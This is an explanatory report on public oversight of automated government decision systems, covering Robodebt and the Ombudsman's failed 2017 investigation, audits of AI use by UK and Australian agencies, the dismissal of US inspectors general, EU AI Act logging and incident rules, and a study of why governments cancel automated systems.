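Britain's National Audit Office said in its July 2023 report on the accounts of the Department for Work and Pensions that the department had limited ability to test a machine-learning model for unfair effects on protected groups. The department was using the model to look for fraud in requests for advances of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit.

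The department carried out a fairness analysis in February 2024 and found statistically significant differences between groups. The auditors had identified the right test, but the public learned the results only in December, after the campaign group Public Law Project obtained the analysis under freedom of information law. The department said its staff still made the final decision on each claim.

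The Australian National Audit Office published *Governance of Artificial Intelligence at the Australian Taxation Office* in February 2025. It judged the tax office's arrangements for governing AI partly effective. The tax office had 43 AI models in use and had not completed data ethics assessments for 74% of them. It agreed to all seven of the auditors' recommendations.

The auditors examined how the tax office managed its models but did not measure the models' error rates. Their findings would therefore support an employee who had complained that managers were skipping assessments, but not one who had reported that a particular model was wrong. Auditing the management of many models costs less than testing one thoroughly, and a national auditor with a limited budget has to choose between them.

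### The Ombudsman's 2017 investigation of Robodebt

The Commonwealth Ombudsman began investigating Robodebt on 10 January 2017, after many complaints. His office used its statutory powers to ask the Department of Human Services for documents, including legal advice, but the department withheld some of them, according to the Ombudsman's *Ombudsman gives evidence at Robodebt Royal Commission* (2023).

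The Department of Social Services also obstructed the Ombudsman. The Royal Commission found that two senior officials from the department met his staff on 16 January and did not mention the department's 2014 legal advice. On 19 February the Ombudsman's office asked for any legal advice the department had on averaging. These dates come from the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026).

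According to Catherine Holmes's overview in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), officials first sent the Ombudsman only the department's 2017 opinion, which said that Human Services could use averaged income "as a last resort" but cited no statute or case. The Ombudsman's staff pressed for earlier advice, and officials then handed over the 2014 document. They claimed the plan had since changed because recipients could correct the tax data, but the original plan had also allowed this. The explanation was also legally weak, because giving people a chance to correct a figure does not make it evidence about those who never reply.

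The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that Human Services had assured Serena Wilson, one of the Social Services officials, in 2015 that it would not use averaging, and that she later learned it had done so. She did not tell the Ombudsman this and instead supported the claim that the scheme was lawful. Telling the Ombudsman would have exposed Human Services' deception, but also her own failure to check that it had kept its word.

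In an April 2017 report, the Ombudsman criticised the online system's many technical problems but did not question whether averaging was lawful. Human Services staff had a good deal of input into the report. The Ombudsman concluded that the system's rules "accurately capture[d] the legislative and policy requirements" and that the debts were accurate on the information available. The finding about the debts meant little, because the complaint was that the department lacked the information it needed.

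Louise Macleod, a former senior assistant ombudsman, told the Royal Commission that her office would have publicly called for an end to the robodebt scheme if it had had the legal material from 2014 (InDaily's *Dept kept documents about robodebt legality from Ombudsman inquiry*, 2023). She had never seen some of the 2014 emails, but her office did receive the formal advice before it published its report, so concealment explains only part of the failure. The Royal Commission found that the acting Ombudsman took none of the steps open to him to resolve the legal question, and that he could still have kept a draft passage about it in the report (The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious*).

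Checking a sample of the debts would have helped more than another legal opinion. By 27 January 2017, Human Services had raised debts based on averaging against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system. The Ombudsman's office relied on the system's rules. If it had picked 100 of those debts at random and asked for employers' fortnightly pay records, it could have measured how many were wrong without depending on anyone's view of the law.

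For the next two years, ministers and officials cited the report against journalists, academics, welfare groups and a Senate committee. The Royal Commission said the investigation "did more harm than good". It must also have made it harder for compliance officers to complain about averaging, because their managers could now point to an independent finding that the rules were correct. In 2018 the Ombudsman raised the legal question again, and Human Services persuaded him not to mention it in his next report.

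The Royal Commission proposed a statutory duty for departments and their staff to use their best endeavours to help the Ombudsman. It also proposed a stronger power for him to obtain information and a log of his communications with departments. The government's central department said in February 2026 that these changes were in place. The duty makes it riskier for an official to stay silent about a document like the 2014 advice, but it does not require an ombudsman to publish his doubts.

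The Commission also wanted each department's legal division to oversee the department's responses to such investigations. That will help only if the lawyers are willing to disclose weak advice, and in 2017 a department lawyer wrote the opinion that misled the Ombudsman.

### The dismissal of US inspectors general

Oversight can fail because officials deceive an ombudsman or because the government removes whoever is doing the checking. Inspectors general work inside American federal agencies and report to both Congress and the agency's head. They take complaints from staff, and the law limits when they can reveal an employee's name without her consent.

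On 24 January 2025 the White House dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email, citing changing priorities. The law required it to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons for each dismissal, but it gave neither. Eight of the inspectors general sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that President Trump had broken the law, but she refused to reinstate them because he could give proper notice and dismiss them again a month later.

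The eight included the inspectors general for Veterans Affairs, Agriculture (which funds food assistance) and Labor (which oversees state unemployment insurance). Their offices stayed open, and career auditors can continue an inquiry under an acting head. There is no public evidence that the dismissals ended an audit of an automated decision system. But an employee considering reporting errors in such a system must now consider whether the inspector general will still be in office when the audit becomes embarrassing, because the ruling gives inspectors general little job security.

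### Australia's unfinished framework

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions. Under this framework, people could seek review, departments would explain in plain language that they use automation, and independent experts could examine the rules and algorithms. The commission also recommended that the government consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions for technical quality, fairness, bias and ease of use. Neither proposal is limited to AI, so both would cover a scheme like Robodebt.

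The Australian Government accepted all 56 numbered recommendations of the Robodebt royal commission, some only in principle (*Government Response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*). Accepting the two on automation committed it only to considering action, not to passing a law. In 2023 it promised to consider both (iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*).

A public consultation ran from 13 November 2024 to 15 January 2025, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025). It drew more than 40 submissions. The department said it would use them for the legal framework but did not mention the audit body. In July 2026 the government listed a framework for federal agencies among its AI safety priorities (Pollock, *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*, 2026).

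Independent MP Kate Chaney introduced her own bill on 7 September 2026. In *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026*, she explains that it would require agencies to disclose where they use automated decisions, provide human oversight and a power to override in high-risk cases, and give people a fast right to review. An override would help staff correct individual cases, but the main measures she lists do not include an audit body. An article on Chaney's website, *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026), says the government was unlikely to support the bill because it was still working on its own safeguards. The parliamentary tracker OPAX, in *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026*, records no progress on the bill since it was introduced.

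In November 2026 the prime minister announced a new AI regulator. Its planned rules include mandatory reporting of AI risks and independent evaluation of the most advanced models, according to Infostart's *Megalakul az AI-hatóság, de kell a „társadalom támogatása” is az úttörő országban* (2026). These rules address a different problem from the one the Royal Commission examined. More than three years after the Commission's report, Australia has neither the legal framework nor a body with a specific duty to audit automated government decisions. The national auditor and the Ombudsman can still examine individual systems, as the Ombudsman did with the aged-care algorithm.

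### Logs, incidents and documents under the EU AI Act

Auditors can check only the records an agency has kept. Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems work. Suppliers and the offices using the systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months.

Six months is a short time to keep logs for a benefit system, where a pattern of errors can take a year to emerge and an appeal may take longer. Article 12 also does not list exactly what a benefit score's log must contain. An office that recorded the final score but not the data behind it might claim to have complied, yet an auditor could not rerun the case.

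Article 73 requires the supplier of a high-risk system to report serious incidents to the market authority. These include breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so a discriminatory score could qualify even if nobody was physically hurt. The supplier must report once it establishes that its system caused the incident or was reasonably likely to have caused it. The deadline is normally 15 days after the supplier, or in some cases the office using the system, becomes aware of the incident, but 10 days if someone has died.

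A dated internal warning could therefore become evidence of when an organisation knew of the problem. The supplier must also investigate, and it must inform the authority before changing the system in any way that could affect a later assessment of the causes. A supplier that wants to avoid a report still has an incentive to dispute the causal link for as long as it can.

Article 77 gives public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, access to the documents that the Act requires for high-risk systems in sensitive fields, including public benefits. If the documents don't show whether a breach occurred, the body can ask the market authority to organise a technical test of the system. An analyst who knows when a supplier tested for bias could tell an equality body exactly what to request.

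The 2026 amendments postponed Article 12 to 2 December 2027 for benefit systems. Articles 73 and 77 have formally applied since 2 August 2026, but they cover only high-risk systems. The rules that classify benefit systems as high-risk also start in December 2027, so the two articles probably have little practical effect on those systems until then. None of these articles would help with a fixed-rule scheme like Robodebt, because they cover only AI.

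### What stops a faulty system

*Automating Public Services*, by Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022), is the largest study of why governments abandon automated systems. It identified 61 systems that governments in Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand and the United States had paused, cancelled or banned. The researchers found them between February and September 2020 by asking experts for examples and searching news stories, official documents and websites. They then coded the factors behind each decision, often recording several for one system.

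| Factor | Systems (of 61) |
|---|---|
| Government doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical government review | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Procurement or ownership problems | 6 |
| Other | 5 |
| Company withdrew the system | 3 |

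The study's counts add up to 147, about 2.4 factors per system. Most audits fall under critical government review, which played a part in 12 cases. The reviewers included American inspectors general, Canada's privacy commissioner and Poland's audit office. Almost all of these cases also involved critical press coverage, so the study can't show what the reviews would have achieved alone.

At most ten of the 19 legal actions went through the courts or a formal complaint, so the table makes the courts' share of the total look larger than it is. The other nine were city councils approving bans on facial recognition or predictive policing. Eighteen of the 61 cases were pre-emptive bans or moratoriums, often on technology that the authority may never have used. Among the 31 systems already in operation, 17 cancellations involved media coverage and 18 followed a government review or legal challenge.

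The table has no separate row for staff concerns. These may have contributed to some of the 31 cases in which governments doubted that a system worked, since officials have to learn of poor results from someone. But public explanations of a cancellation seldom need to identify who first noticed the fault. The method also tends to overstate the influence of the press, because the researchers looked for cases in news reports and could easily miss a tool that a manager dropped quietly. They did not count faulty systems that survived similar criticism, so the table can't show which kind of pressure works best.

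In Robodebt, one of the study's 12 detailed cases, members of an appeals tribunal overturned several debts because averaging could not prove them. Human Services corrected those cases but ignored the tribunal's reasoning, which was easier to do because the tribunal did not publish its decisions. In August 2018 an outside law firm advised in a draft that officials could not determine entitlement by averaging, but the department responsible never had the advice finalised.

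Two people then went to the Federal Court in 2019. In the first case, government lawyers advised Human Services that averaging income could not establish the debt. The department recalculated the debt in the hope of ending the case, but it also sought the Solicitor-General's opinion, as its lawyers had suggested. That opinion led the government to settle the second case and accept a court declaration that averaged income was not enough to establish a debt. Human Services could not disregard that declaration as it had disregarded the tribunal's decisions.
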